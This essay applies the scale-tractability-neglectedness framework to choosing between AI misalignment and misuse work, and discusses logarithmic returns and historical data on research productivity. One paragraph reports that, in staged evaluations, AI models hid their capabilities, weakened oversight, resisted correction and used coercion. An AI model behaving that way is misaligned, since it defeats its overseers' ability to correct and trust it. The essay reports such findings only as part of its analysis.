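# Scale, tractability and neglectedness in choosing between AI misalignment and AI misuse

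## The three factors and the two kinds of AI risk

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is a method for estimating how much good one more unit of money or labour would do if spent on a particular problem. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of helping others, use it to compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and nuclear war. It can also compare closely related problems. For example, a foundation with another million dollars for AI safety, or a researcher who has just finished a doctorate and wants to work on it, could use the framework to choose between misalignment and misuse. Misalignment is the danger that an AI system pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intend. Misuse is the danger that an AI system does what a person wants when that person intends harm.

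### Where the method came from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the framework around 2013, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *ITN framework*. He was then working on GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. GiveWell had started by looking for the best charities, and GiveWell Labs by looking for the best projects. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) decided to focus on "causes" instead, because he and his colleagues kept finding that they could not judge a project until they knew who else was funding work around it. A cause is roughly a set of problems whose workers tend to deal with one another and need overlapping knowledge. For each cause, they would ask what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who was already working on it, and they would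 favour causes that received little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability.

About a year later, Karnofsky's *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* defined three criteria for political causes. Importance was the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large victory, tractability was the prospect of winning one, and crowdedness was how much existing advocacy pushed for similar goals. He warned that the criteria overlap. Valuing a "medium victory" requires some idea of what is achievable, and gaps in existing advocacy are a reason to think a newcomer might succeed. He thought his team could distinguish enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant policy areas, but could not be much more precise.

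The mathematics arrived from another direction. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, wanted to know the value of research on questions such as nuclear fusion, where nobody can say how much work a solution will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt was writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In his simplest case, people have so far spent a total of z on the problem, and one more dollar now raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar is worth

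k × B × 1/z.

Cotton-Barratt noticed that these terms matched the informal criteria, with B as the scale of the problem, 1/z as its neglectedness and k as its tractability. He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor model, and he took the resemblance as some evidence that the model was sound. The evidence is fairly weak, because assuming that each dollar's effect is inversely proportional to z builds neglectedness into the formula from the start.

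Cotton-Barratt used fusion research to illustrate a variant of the formula for problems that other people are also funding. He supposed that the world spends $5 billion a year on the research, that a solution would bring $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level. Tractability is then 0.5 divided by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Multiplying by $1,000 billion and dividing by $5 billion gives about $22 of expected benefit for each extra dollar. The inputs are rough guesses, and he offered the result only as a reason to repeat the calculation with better ones.

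In April 2016, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, published a scoring system based on Cotton-Barratt's version. The following February, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) replaced the qualitative score for tractability with a measurable quantity, the percentage of the problem that people would expect to solve by doubling the resources spent on it.

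### Three fractions and their product

The current definitions appear in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Written as fractions, they are these:

| Factor | Question in words | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good would solving the whole problem do? | good done ÷ share of the problem solved |
| Tractability | What share of the problem would a doubling of effort solve? | share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources |
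| Neglectedness | How little effort does the problem get already? | proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

The factors go by different names. Karnofsky wrote "importance" for scale, and 80,000 Hours writes "solvability" for tractability. In the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) preferred "uncrowdedness" to neglectedness, because people sometimes call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more money, which is what the calculation is meant to determine. The last fraction in the table is one divided by current spending. If the world spends $100 million on a problem, one more dollar increases spending by one part in 100 million.

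Multiplying the three fractions cancels "share of the problem solved", which is on the bottom of one and the top of the next. "Proportional increase in resources" cancels in the same way, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

Take a made-up problem on which people spend $50 million a year, and suppose that doubling this would solve 5% of it. An extra million raises spending by 2%, so it solves roughly 2% of 5%, or 0.1% of the problem. If people were already spending $500 million, and nothing else differed, the same million would solve 0.01%. (This treats every dollar in the doubling as equally productive. If returns diminish logarithmically, the first million buys about 1.4 times as much as that, but the correction is the same for every problem and drops out of any comparison.)

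Cotton-Barratt derived the factorisation by taking the value of a little extra work and inserting terms that cancel out, a step he called "mathematically trivial". He argued that the separate factors are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Because the factorisation is an identity, it holds for every problem and gives no information about any of them. It yields predictions only with the added assumption that tractability stays the same as spending grows, which amounts to assuming logarithmic returns. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, treats logarithmic returns as the most plausible pattern and derives a practical rule from them: of two problems similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

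### The next dollar and all the dollars

The product of the three factors is a marginal value, the good that one more unit of resources would do given what people are already spending. It is easy to confuse with the importance of the whole problem. Cotton-Barratt illustrated the difference with two places to dig for gold. One holds a little gold that is very easy to get out, and the other holds a lot that takes more work. The first digger should go to the small site, but the next ten should go to the big one, because the first will already have taken most of the small site's gold. Which site has priority depends on whether the question is about the next digger or the whole workforce. He applied this to climate change, which might deserve an enormous share of the world's total spending and still be a poor choice for one more donor, because so many others have already given.

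Someone could likewise believe that the world should ultimately spend far more on preventing AI misuse than on preventing misalignment, and still advise the next researcher to work on misalignment. That advice would go out of date, because it depends on current spending and each researcher who follows it reduces the value of another doing the same.

### Scoring

Problems differ so widely on these factors that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference means a factor of ten. For example, a problem that scores 6 on neglectedness gets a tenth of the resources of one that scores 4. Because the scores are logarithmic, users add the three scores instead of multiplying the three factors.

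Its standard example compares global health, on which the world spends about $300 billion a year, with work against factory farming, which gets under $100 million. That makes factory farming more than 1,000 times as neglected. On the scoring table, spending of about $100 billion scores 0 points for neglectedness and spending of $100 million scores 6. Global health would still rank higher if its combined score for scale and solvability exceeded factory farming's by more than six points.

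80,000 Hours equates a total score of 28 with one extra person cutting existential risk, the risk that civilisation comes to an end, by 0.001%. For example, a problem could score 16 for scale (solving it would lower the risk of extinction by 10%), 8 for solvability (doubling the effort would solve all of it) and 4 for neglectedness (10,000 people already work on it). Another 10,000 people would then remove the whole 10%, so each would remove 0.001% on average.

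80,000 Hours puts modest trust in these totals. When two problems differ by four points or more, a factor of a hundred, its staff are reasonably confident that the higher-scoring one is better to work on. They consider a gap of three or less a close call. Some scores imply that work on one problem does 10,000 times as much good as work on another, but they do not believe the real differences are that large. They also hesitate to score any problem as extremely neglected. Unless they have searched thoroughly, they assume that someone is spending at least $1 million on it.

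### What counts as effort

Measuring neglectedness requires deciding which people and money to count. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, which is aimed at the problem, from indirect effort, which is aimed at something else but still helps. For example, very few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, but a vast amount of biomedical research answers related questions, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress so far has probably come from that research. It counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness, because indirect effort is so hard to measure. It accounts for indirect effort under solvability instead, since doubling direct effort will solve less of the problem if people with other goals have already tried many of the promising approaches.

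Both AI risks attract indirect effort. A company that trains its model to follow instructions more faithfully, because customers pay for that, is doing some work against misalignment. A bank that secures its computers against all kinds of fraud is doing some work against misuse. An analyst may count this indirect effort as long as she treats both problems the same way. If she counts every police officer and security engineer as working against misuse, but only self-described alignment researchers as working against misalignment, her counting method alone will make misalignment look much more neglected.

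A single year's budget is also not quite the same measure for both risks, because past spending stays relevant for different lengths of time. 80,000 Hours points out in a note to its career guide that malaria nets last about two years, so only spending within that period counts. A malaria vaccine needs inventing only once, so all past research spending counts. A lasting technical solution to misalignment would resemble the vaccine, whereas much of the work against misuse, such as catching offenders and patching software, resembles the nets.

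### Misalignment, misuse and incompetence

Misalignment has been observed, at least in the laboratory. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that in staged tests AI models have concealed what they could do, weakened the oversight they were under, resisted correction and used coercion to reach their goals. Musheno adds that none of this is evidence that released models are malicious. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user's aim is harmful. For example, someone who wants to start an epidemic might ask a model how to grow a dangerous pathogen and get a correct answer. A head of government who used AI systems to make his hold on power permanent would also be misusing them, which is usually called power concentration.

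The taxonomy *Risk Areas* distinguishes misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI system. It also includes mistakes, in which a system causes harm without realising it, and structural risks, in which harm arises among many agents and no single one is at fault.

A simpler, older division separates misalignment, misuse and incompetence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave it in a talk, "Current work in AI alignment", and *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* (Peter4444, 2022), a short pseudonymous forum post, repeats it. A misaligned system does not try to do what people want. In misuse, the system does what someone wants, but that person is hostile or (in the post's wording, which is wider than usual) incompetent. An incompetent system tries to do what people want and fails, perhaps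 because it is unreliable or understands humans badly.

Comparisons usually leave out incompetence at this point. Peter4444 gave three reasons for doing so, without much confidence in the conclusion. First, people will not use a system that is obviously no good. Second, companies already have strong financial motives to make their systems more competent. Third, Christiano worried less about incompetence because he thought, or hoped, that an AI system could avoid catastrophe without a deep understanding of human beings. The second reason is an argument from neglectedness, since philanthropists need not fund work that the market already pays for. The first is weaker because people may rely on a system that usually works but fails badly on rare occasions. It is a better reason to expect few extinction-scale catastrophes than to expect few accidents.

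The two remaining problems are not independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, a journal article on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-like range), argue that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe and that an aligned one would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. Reducing the first risk can increase the second, because a system that reliably does as it is told will also do so for bad people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung hold that alignment methods could in principle avoid this. Where current methods do not, an additional alignment researcher's work also increases the risk of misuse, which offsets some of its benefit. The three fractions leave out this effect because they are worked out for each problem separately.

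### The claim

Many people in AI safety are persuaded that the next researcher or the next million dollars should go to misalignment because it has few opponents, while misuse already has many, including governments, police forces, security firms and AI companies that fear scandal and lawsuits. Suppose that people devote ten times as much to misuse as to misalignment. Misalignment then has a tenfold advantage on neglectedness, and it keeps some of that advantage unless misuse is at least ten times as good a target on scale and tractability multiplied together. On 80,000 Hours' scale, a factor of ten is two points, which its staff would call a close call. For misalignment to have a clear lead, the gap in effort has to be a good deal wider than ten to one, or misalignment has to lead on scale or tractability as well.

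## The theory behind logarithmic returns to effort

The argument that the next researcher should work on misalignment because few people do depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth million dollars solved as much of a problem as the first, the amount already spent would not matter. 80,000 Hours assumes logarithmic returns, under which every doubling of resources brings the same gain. Cotton-Barratt gave two arguments for this assumption, one about a single problem that nobody yet knows how to solve and the other about a whole field of research.

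### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt had in mind problems, such as fusion or writing down precisely what humans value, that people need to solve only once and that do not closely resemble anything whose cost they already know. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but an accountant could estimate the cost.

He supposed that each such problem has a threshold, D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the whole problem. Since D is unknown, an investor can only have a probability for each value it might take. Cotton-Barratt counted someone as ignorant of the difficulty if there is no tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, in which they would put D with more than about 30% confidence. On a logarithmic scale, where each factor of ten takes up the same width, that person's probabilities should form a low, wide, fairly smooth hump. Cotton-Barratt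 replaced the hump with a flat box that runs from x, the lowest plausible difficulty, to y, the highest. In the box, D is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is the share of the box that z has covered:

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Suppose the box runs from $10 million to $100 billion. It spans four factors of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing D, so it meets his test for ignorance. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21 and that of 2 is 0.69, so each doubling of spending adds 0.69/9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion adds the same amount as going from $10 million to $20 million, although it costs a thousand times as much.

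These are the odds before anyone starts work, and they change if the work fails. If people have spent $200 million without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, D must be more than $200 million. Cotton-Barratt cuts off the part of the box below that point, which held 33% of the probability in the example, and scales up the rest to total 100%. The remaining box runs from $200 million to $100 billion, a factor of 500, whose natural logarithm is 6.21. The next doubling of spending therefore has a 0.69/6.21 chance of producing a solution, or about 11%.

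For one more dollar, the chance is

1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

The 1/z is neglectedness, and the rest is tractability, the constant k in the formula Cotton-Barratt later published for cost-effectiveness. A further million dollars has about one chance in 1,240 of solving the example problem when people have already spent $200 million, and about one in 7,800 when they have spent $2 billion. The next million is therefore about 6.3 times as valuable when past spending is ten times lower. The ratio is less than ten because the problem with more spending is closer to the upper limit of its range. It would be exactly ten if there were no upper limit, a version Cotton-Barratt also considered. Someone who knows nothing at all about the scale of a problem should use a Pareto distribution, in which the chance from an extra dollar is α/z for a fixed number α. He noted that this also has odd consequences, since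 it makes every problem solvable in the end and leaves a real chance of solving it at any minute.

He acknowledged that the flat box is an approximation. No distribution can be flat over the whole logarithmic scale, because its probabilities would not add up to 100%. In the example he drew, the box was rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. Investors also usually know more than just the fact that they have not succeeded yet. For instance, they can be nearly certain that another $100 will not produce fusion power today.

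finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, considered people who replace the range of plausible costs with a single best guess. Suppose the best guess for the cost of solving a problem is $300 million, and the world is going to spend $200 million on it. A donor with another $200 million might conclude that the donation will decide whether the problem is solved. In the example above, it would raise the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points, or by only 5 if the plausible range ran from $1 million to $1 trillion. finm worried that people make a milder version of this mistake about AI alignment, because they often treat it as all-or-nothing. He recommended a "moderate fatalism", in which people accept that they will probably not make the difference but do the work anyway because a small chance is worth it.

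Cotton-Barratt replied under the post that single guesses can also make people too pessimistic. If the best guess is that a solution will cost $1 billion, the extra $200 million looks useless, although the problem may cost less to solve. He added that extra work often affects when a solution arrives, not whether it does, except where people need it by a particular date. Misalignment is plausibly such an exception, because a solution that arrives after a catastrophe is worth very little.

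### A field of many problems

The argument so far gives logarithmic returns only in expectation. In hindsight, progress on a single problem of this kind comes all at once. Cotton-Barratt's other argument is about the progress that a whole field actually makes. Its conclusion is that in an area with many disparate problems, the total benefit tends to rise with the logarithm of the resources invested, over a reasonable range. Cotton-Barratt called this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" in the loose sense of Moore's law.

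Cotton-Barratt assumed that the difficulties of the problems are spread fairly smoothly over several factors of ten, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable than easier ones, and that no single problem is worth far more than the next best. A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost about $10 million and ten that cost about $100 million. If people start with the easiest, the first ten cost $10 million in total, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion. Each group produces about the same benefit, because benefit does not depend on difficulty. Returns are therefore logarithmic, meaning that spending must rise about tenfold each time to buy the same gain.

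People with full information would instead start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar. The result is much the same, because the ratio of benefit to cost also ranges over several factors of ten. As long as benefits vary less widely than costs, each factor of ten in the middle of that range yields a similar total.

At the other extreme, people who know nothing about the problems might put equal effort into all of them. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra unit of work should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units, but in the spreadsheet it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. The value falls more slowly than logarithmic returns predict because effort concentrates on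 fewer problems as people solve the others. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this was mostly an artefact, since growing fields usually take on more questions. Real researchers have partial knowledge of the problems, so he expected their returns to lie between the two extremes.

If the resources going into a field grow exponentially, logarithmic returns imply steady progress each year, so the law can be tested against history. Cotton-Barratt says the reasoning breaks down when a field is new, when returns may be better than logarithmic, and when it is nearly finished, when they may be worse. AI safety is a new field, so its returns may be better than logarithmic.

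The assumption that no one problem dominates may also fail for the two AI risks. If preventing engineered pandemics accounted for most of the value of work against misuse, the single-problem model would suit misuse better than the model of a field. The same would be true of misalignment if most of the value of working on it came from solving one central difficulty. In either case, an analyst could still use logarithmic returns to describe the expected returns to effort, but the actual returns would probably not follow that curve.

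### How far tractability can differ between problems

If returns are logarithmic, tractability is constant within one problem, but it could still differ enormously between problems. Thomas Kwa (2022) argued that it usually does not in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*.

Kwa began with an imaginary conversation. Amy says that cause A is 300 times as large as cause B. Bernard agrees but suggests that A might be 100 times less tractable, which would cut its advantage to three. Kwa thought this was a much stronger claim than Bernard realised. Suppose a baseline problem has a 10% chance of being solved when resources double. A problem ten times less tractable gains only 1% per doubling, so it needs ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, to reach 10%. Kwa thought that most solvable problems do better than that. With a thousand times today's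 resources, he said, humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be solved at the next doubling, and opportunities that easy are rare among large, neglected problems. Tractability would therefore usually vary by no more than about a hundredfold.

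In the comments, someone asked whether he had assumed his conclusion. He had not quite, but logarithmic returns alone do not limit how small the gain from a doubling can be. The limit comes from the judgement that a thousandfold increase would usually achieve a lot. Cotton-Barratt's box gives that judgement some support. For the next doubling to have only a 1% chance of solving the problem, the box would have to extend a hundred doublings beyond current spending, to about 10³⁰ times as much money, which is above any plausible upper limit. Tractability can still be very low if the problem may have no solution, because a 90% chance of impossibility reduces the chance of success from each doubling to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

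Commenters on the post also considered a high-school student who has worked on a mathematics problem for 100 hours without success, and asked how likely the student would be to solve it in another 100 hours. One thought the chance was probably above 1%, even for a problem that looks very hard, because the student might find some trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable for a student who had used up every known technique and could not learn new ones. It remained unclear whether real fields are more like the student who can learn new material or the one who cannot.

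A hundredfold limit on differences in tractability is informative when comparing causes as different as malaria and asteroid defence, because their scale and neglectedness can differ by much more. It helps less in choosing between misalignment and misuse. If misuse gets ten times the resources that misalignment does, as before, it could also be ten times as tractable, which would cancel the difference in neglectedness without either problem being unusual by Kwa's standard.

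### Problems that do not follow the pattern

Kwa listed circumstances in which his argument fails, including problems with linear returns. When people are paid to haul away a pile of rubbish, for example, the last load costs about as much as the first. The relevant estimate for such a problem is the share solved per dollar, and past spending matters only because it leaves less rubbish. Some work against misuse may also have linear returns over a wide range. If investigating one more suspicious account costs a company the same however many it has already investigated, the size of its existing team is not a reason against enlarging it.

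Other problems may be impossible, or nobody may know how to begin. Kwa's example is teleportation. Even if the true laws of physics allow it, present theory does not, so a would-be teleportation researcher might do best to study another branch of physics in the hope of a new theory. One commenter applied this to misalignment, citing Rob Bensinger's remark that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, saw no promising way to tackle the core of the problem. Anyone who agrees with the institute should treat misalignment as an exception to the hundredfold range and want a very large lead on scale or neglectedness before choosing it.

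In an extremely neglected field, the first doublings of effort may achieve almost nothing, and later ones more. Another commenter looked into adaptation to extreme heat as an area for grants and found no organisations working on it, so there was nobody to fund.

People also sometimes know roughly where the threshold lies. A comment on the post gave the COVID-19 vaccine as an example. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million was plainly less promising than going from $100 billion to $200 billion, which might have made a real difference, because neither of the smaller sums could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Under logarithmic returns, the two doublings would have been equally promising. Early money can be valuable because it attracts more, but in this case governments were obviously going to spend heavily anyway.

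Cotton-Barratt had described the general form of such cases. If a project includes a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort, it has no chance of success below 1,000, however uncertain the rest is. If a slow but certain method takes 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at 100,000. Below that, while people are looking for a quicker method, returns may still be roughly logarithmic.

### Whether neglectedness belongs in the calculation

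Some effective altruists accept that returns often diminish but think that including neglectedness in the formula does more harm than good. They point out that the terms that cancel correspond to nothing in the real world, so an analyst could put any other quantity in the numerator of one fraction and the denominator of the next without changing the answer. The neglectedness fraction also requires dividing by zero when nobody has yet spent anything on a problem.

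The division by zero rarely matters in practice, because nearly every problem has received some resources and most contributions are small relative to the total. Cotton-Barratt defended the cancelled terms by arguing that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, but whether they are depends on the problem.

A more serious doubt is whether additional work achieves less in crowded areas. A large field may have economies of scale, and its early members may have done groundwork that makes later work more productive. Its workers may also have chosen projects poorly and missed good ones. If people chose causes sensibly, a crowd would even be a sign that a cause was worth joining.

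Defenders answer that people compare projects within a cause much more carefully than they compare causes, so the number of people working on a cause is weak evidence of how good it is. They add that even people choosing projects at random would use up some of the best ones. This second argument applies only to newcomers who can recognise the best remaining projects.

John Halstead, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, had a different complaint. He argued that anyone who can fill in all three factors as 80,000 Hours defines them already knows the good done per dollar, which is the figure people lack when they turn to the framework. If they can estimate that figure directly, they don't need to measure the whole problem or add up everyone else's spending. A charity that knows what it costs to save one more life with malaria nets does not need to know the world's malaria budget.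 Halstead preferred to define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, which depends on neglectedness as well as political opposition, financial incentives and the need for coordination. An analyst would first rank problems by scale relative to current spending, then judge whether the other influences were strong enough to change the order.

One reply is that the separate factors are easier to estimate, with technical AI safety as an example. Few people could say how much good $1,000 would do there, but people might have views on how good it would be to solve the problem, how much money already goes into it and what twice as many researchers would achieve. I find this persuasive for two of the three.

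An analyst can count current spending on a problem and argue about the value of solving it, but the effect of doubling that spending is nearly as much of a guess as the effect of adding $1,000.

*How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a doctoral thesis chapter that its author posted after reading Halstead, defends the three factors on narrower grounds. When returns diminish, an analyst needs to know how high the curve of benefits rises, its shape and how far along it the world already is. If returns are constant, the world's position on the curve doesn't matter, and the analyst needs only the scale of the problem and the cost of solving a fixed share of it.

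The chapter also questions whether anyone can rate a problem "as a whole", except to screen it out. An analyst can dismiss a perpetual motion machine without seeing the blueprints, because no version would work. But to compare serious candidates, she has to base her figures on the best particular solutions she knows of. On this view, someone who ranks misalignment above misuse is claiming that the best available project against misalignment beats the best available project against misuse. The number of people in each field is at most indirect evidence for that claim.

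### Leverage as a replacement

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, accepted the usual definitions but showed that the word "tractability" fits them badly when returns are not logarithmic. Let X be the progress made on a problem and W the work done so far. With logarithmic returns, X = a × log W, and tractability is the constant a, which reflects how hard the problem is overall. With linear returns, X = W, and tractability by the same definition equals W. The problem then seems to get more tractable as more work is done, although each hour of work achieves as much as before.

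They proposed a different split. If W₀ is the total work needed for a full solution and X₀ is the value of X at that point, then

progress from one more unit of work = (X₀ ÷ W₀) × leverage.

The term in brackets is the average progress per unit of work, which measures how easy the whole problem is. Leverage is how many times more than the average the next unit achieves. Suppose that a problem would take $10 billion to solve, so that the average $100 million solves 1% of it. If the next $100 million would solve 4%, leverage is 4. Leverage falls as work accumulates when returns diminish, and stays at 1 when they are linear. (Kwa's post mentions a looser use of "leverage", for the share of a problem solved per extra dollar.)

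Leverage measures the remaining easy gains directly instead of inferring them from past spending, so it can be high even in a crowded field. But calculating it requires knowing W₀, and nobody knows how much work it would take to solve misalignment. The logarithmic model is meant for problems where that amount is unknown.

### Common mistakes in quick estimates

People misapply logarithmic returns even where they are a fair assumption. Estimates based on them are most reliable for narrow problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and less so for problems that are broader and harder to picture solving. One mistake is to assume that enough money would solve a whole problem when the available methods can reach only part of it. Technical alignment research, for instance, might never bring the danger from uncontrolled AI systems close to zero, because someone still has to use the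 results. An analyst who counts the whole danger as the scale should therefore lower the tractability to match.

Kwa's hundredfold range can also be misused. Suppose a programme aims to vaccinate 100 people, and its advocate redefines the aim to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The scale rises about a thousandfold, and spending hardly changes. If the advocate assumes that tractability has fallen at most a hundredfold, the programme looks at least ten times better, although the next dollar still goes to the same 100 people. A related mistake is to define a problem broadly when measuring its scale but narrowly when counting the resources it gets, which inflates the product of scale and neglectedness.

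Multiplying averages can go wrong as well. finm imagined a puzzle-setter who tosses a coin to decide which of two puzzles goes into a box. One is almost impossible and pays $1,000, and the other is trivially easy and pays $1. Multiplying the average prize of about $500 by the average chance of success, about a half, gives $250, but the box is worth less than $1 because the large prize comes only with the almost impossible puzzle. Scale and tractability may be linked in the same way for misalignment. If AI systems turn out to be easy to align, companies will probably manage it and the danger is small. If they turn out to be very hard to align, the danger is large and an extra researcher achieves little. Multiplying average scale by average tractability would then overstate the value of the work.

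An analyst can avoid some of these problems with a more direct method. She looks at what a field achieved in the past year, estimates how much that was worth, and then estimates how much a second team of the same size and skill would have added. She might decide on the same amount, or half as much if she thinks the best projects already have people. She still has to guess, but about known people and projects.

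### A prior for the ignorant

The comment about COVID-19 vaccines on Kwa's post described logarithmic returns as essentially an "ignorance prior", the belief to start from when nothing is known about a problem's structure. The commenter thought that progress actually follows a logarithmic curve, through many small contributions, in far fewer cases than those where the curve is a sensible expectation in advance. Evidence that a problem has a known threshold, a fixed cost per unit or a single missing idea should replace the logarithmic assumption.

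Analysts have more evidence about the returns to effort on misuse than on misalignment. Police forces, banks and software companies have records of what it costs to catch an offender or close a security hole, and an analyst can use those figures to estimate directly what another million dollars would achieve. Her estimate for misalignment will depend more on the logarithmic prior. Applying the same curve to both problems ignores what she knows about misuse.

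## Historical data on returns and on building a field

If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make steady progress. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) looked for that pattern in science, medicine, manufacturing and personal consumption.

### Discoveries, drugs and computer chips

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already reported the pattern in science. In 1978 he argued that first-rate discoveries came at a constant rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, and he inferred that returns were logarithmic. Rescher started from the data and then looked for an explanation, while Cotton-Barratt predicted the pattern from a theoretical model before he came across Rescher's work. That gives their agreement a little more weight, although Rescher's figures depend on somebody's judgement of which discoveries were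 first-rate.

Cotton-Barratt's first example was drug development. The number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown roughly linearly, while the resources spent on developing them had grown exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, but he conceded that the exhaustion of easy discoveries might not be the whole cause. If clinical trials also became more expensive over those decades, for example, the curve would look the same.

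A roughly straight line is also consistent with other concave curves, which flatten as resources grow. If progress rose with the fifth root of resources, for example, two successive doublings of resources would add 15% and 17% of the starting level of progress. Under logarithmic returns, the two gains would be equal. Few historical records are clean enough to reveal such a small difference, so the drug data show only that returns diminish steeply and are close to logarithmic.

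In manufacturing, each doubling of the total quantity produced tends to cut the cost of a unit by a fixed percentage, a pattern economists call an experience curve. Cotton-Barratt derived it from logarithmic returns by assuming that the effort spent on learning to produce more cheaply is proportional to production, and that separate improvements multiply, so that two which would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. The curve is logarithmic only if one measures progress in percentages. If a $100 product gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, the first three doublings save $20, $16 and $12.80 per unit.

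Computer chips show how much the choice of units matters. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. They found similar declines in research productivity across industries, products and firms. An 18-fold rise over about four decades is growth of roughly 7% a year, so exponentially growing effort has produced a constant percentage improvement each year. That relationship is logarithmic if progress is measured as percentage improvement.

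If progress means the number of components on a chip, the same history shows rising returns. Density that doubles every two years doubles 20 times in 40 years, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only about four doublings. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas were becoming harder to find in the specification that Bloom and colleagues used, but asks why that should be the benchmark. For AI risk, what matters is the value of one more unit of progress. Halving the chance of a catastrophe is worth less when the chance is already small, so equal percentage improvements would have diminishing value.

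Cotton-Barratt's remaining example was quality of life, which rises roughly with the logarithm of a person's consumption. He attributed this to the wide range of prices at which people can improve their lives, from clean drinking water to a mansion. But consumers know roughly what each purchase will do for them, while researchers usually don't know which of their projects will work, so consumer spending is a poor guide to research spending.

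### How long conjectures last

Kwa's argument that tractability varies little between problems relied partly on data from mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts, a research group, recorded when mathematicians had posed and settled conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The group made the list in 2014 and updated it in 2020. It then estimated the fraction still open after a given number of years, using a standard statistical method that allows for conjectures nobody has settled yet. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely, which means that mathematicians settle about 0.6% of the remaining conjectures each year.

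Kwa noted that the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, and concluded that returns to mathematical effort are roughly logarithmic. This is close to right only while most conjectures are unsolved. If total effort grows by 3% a year, it doubles about every 23 years, and in that time mathematicians settle 13% of the conjectures still open. The next doubling settles 13% of a smaller remainder, so each doubling settles fewer conjectures than the last. This matches Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem with no upper limit on its difficulty. The calculation leaves out how many people worked on each conjecture, which nobody recorded.

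Bergal listed several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would probably make the estimated half-life too short. They may also remember a conjecture because it was hard, which would make the estimate too long.

The link between mathematicians and proofs may also be weakening. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who works at Anthropic, refuted the almost 90-year-old Jacobian conjecture with the help of the company's AI model. A count of mathematicians would miss most of that effort. Earlier AI successes are more informative about neglectedness. Signpost News reports that, according to Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, they came largely from easy problems that had received little scrutiny. Neglected problems were a good place to look,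 but mathematicians had already stated them precisely and agreed on what would count as a solution.

### Fields that never grew

Drug companies, chip makers and famous conjectures appear in these data because they attracted sustained effort. A field that three people worked on for five years and then abandoned leaves no curve to fit. If ten small fields start, one survives and the other nine produce nothing, a historian who studies only the survivor will overstate what early money achieves by a factor of ten. The data can also understate what early money achieves, because some fields that failed might have succeeded with a little more.

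The only direct evidence Cotton-Barratt gave on young fields came from Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root one in young fields. Under a square-root law, an extra unit of effort achieves about a third as much in a field that has already received ten times the effort, compared with a tenth as much under a logarithmic law. A field that is ten times more neglected therefore gains one point on 80,000 Hours' scale under the square-root law, rather than two.

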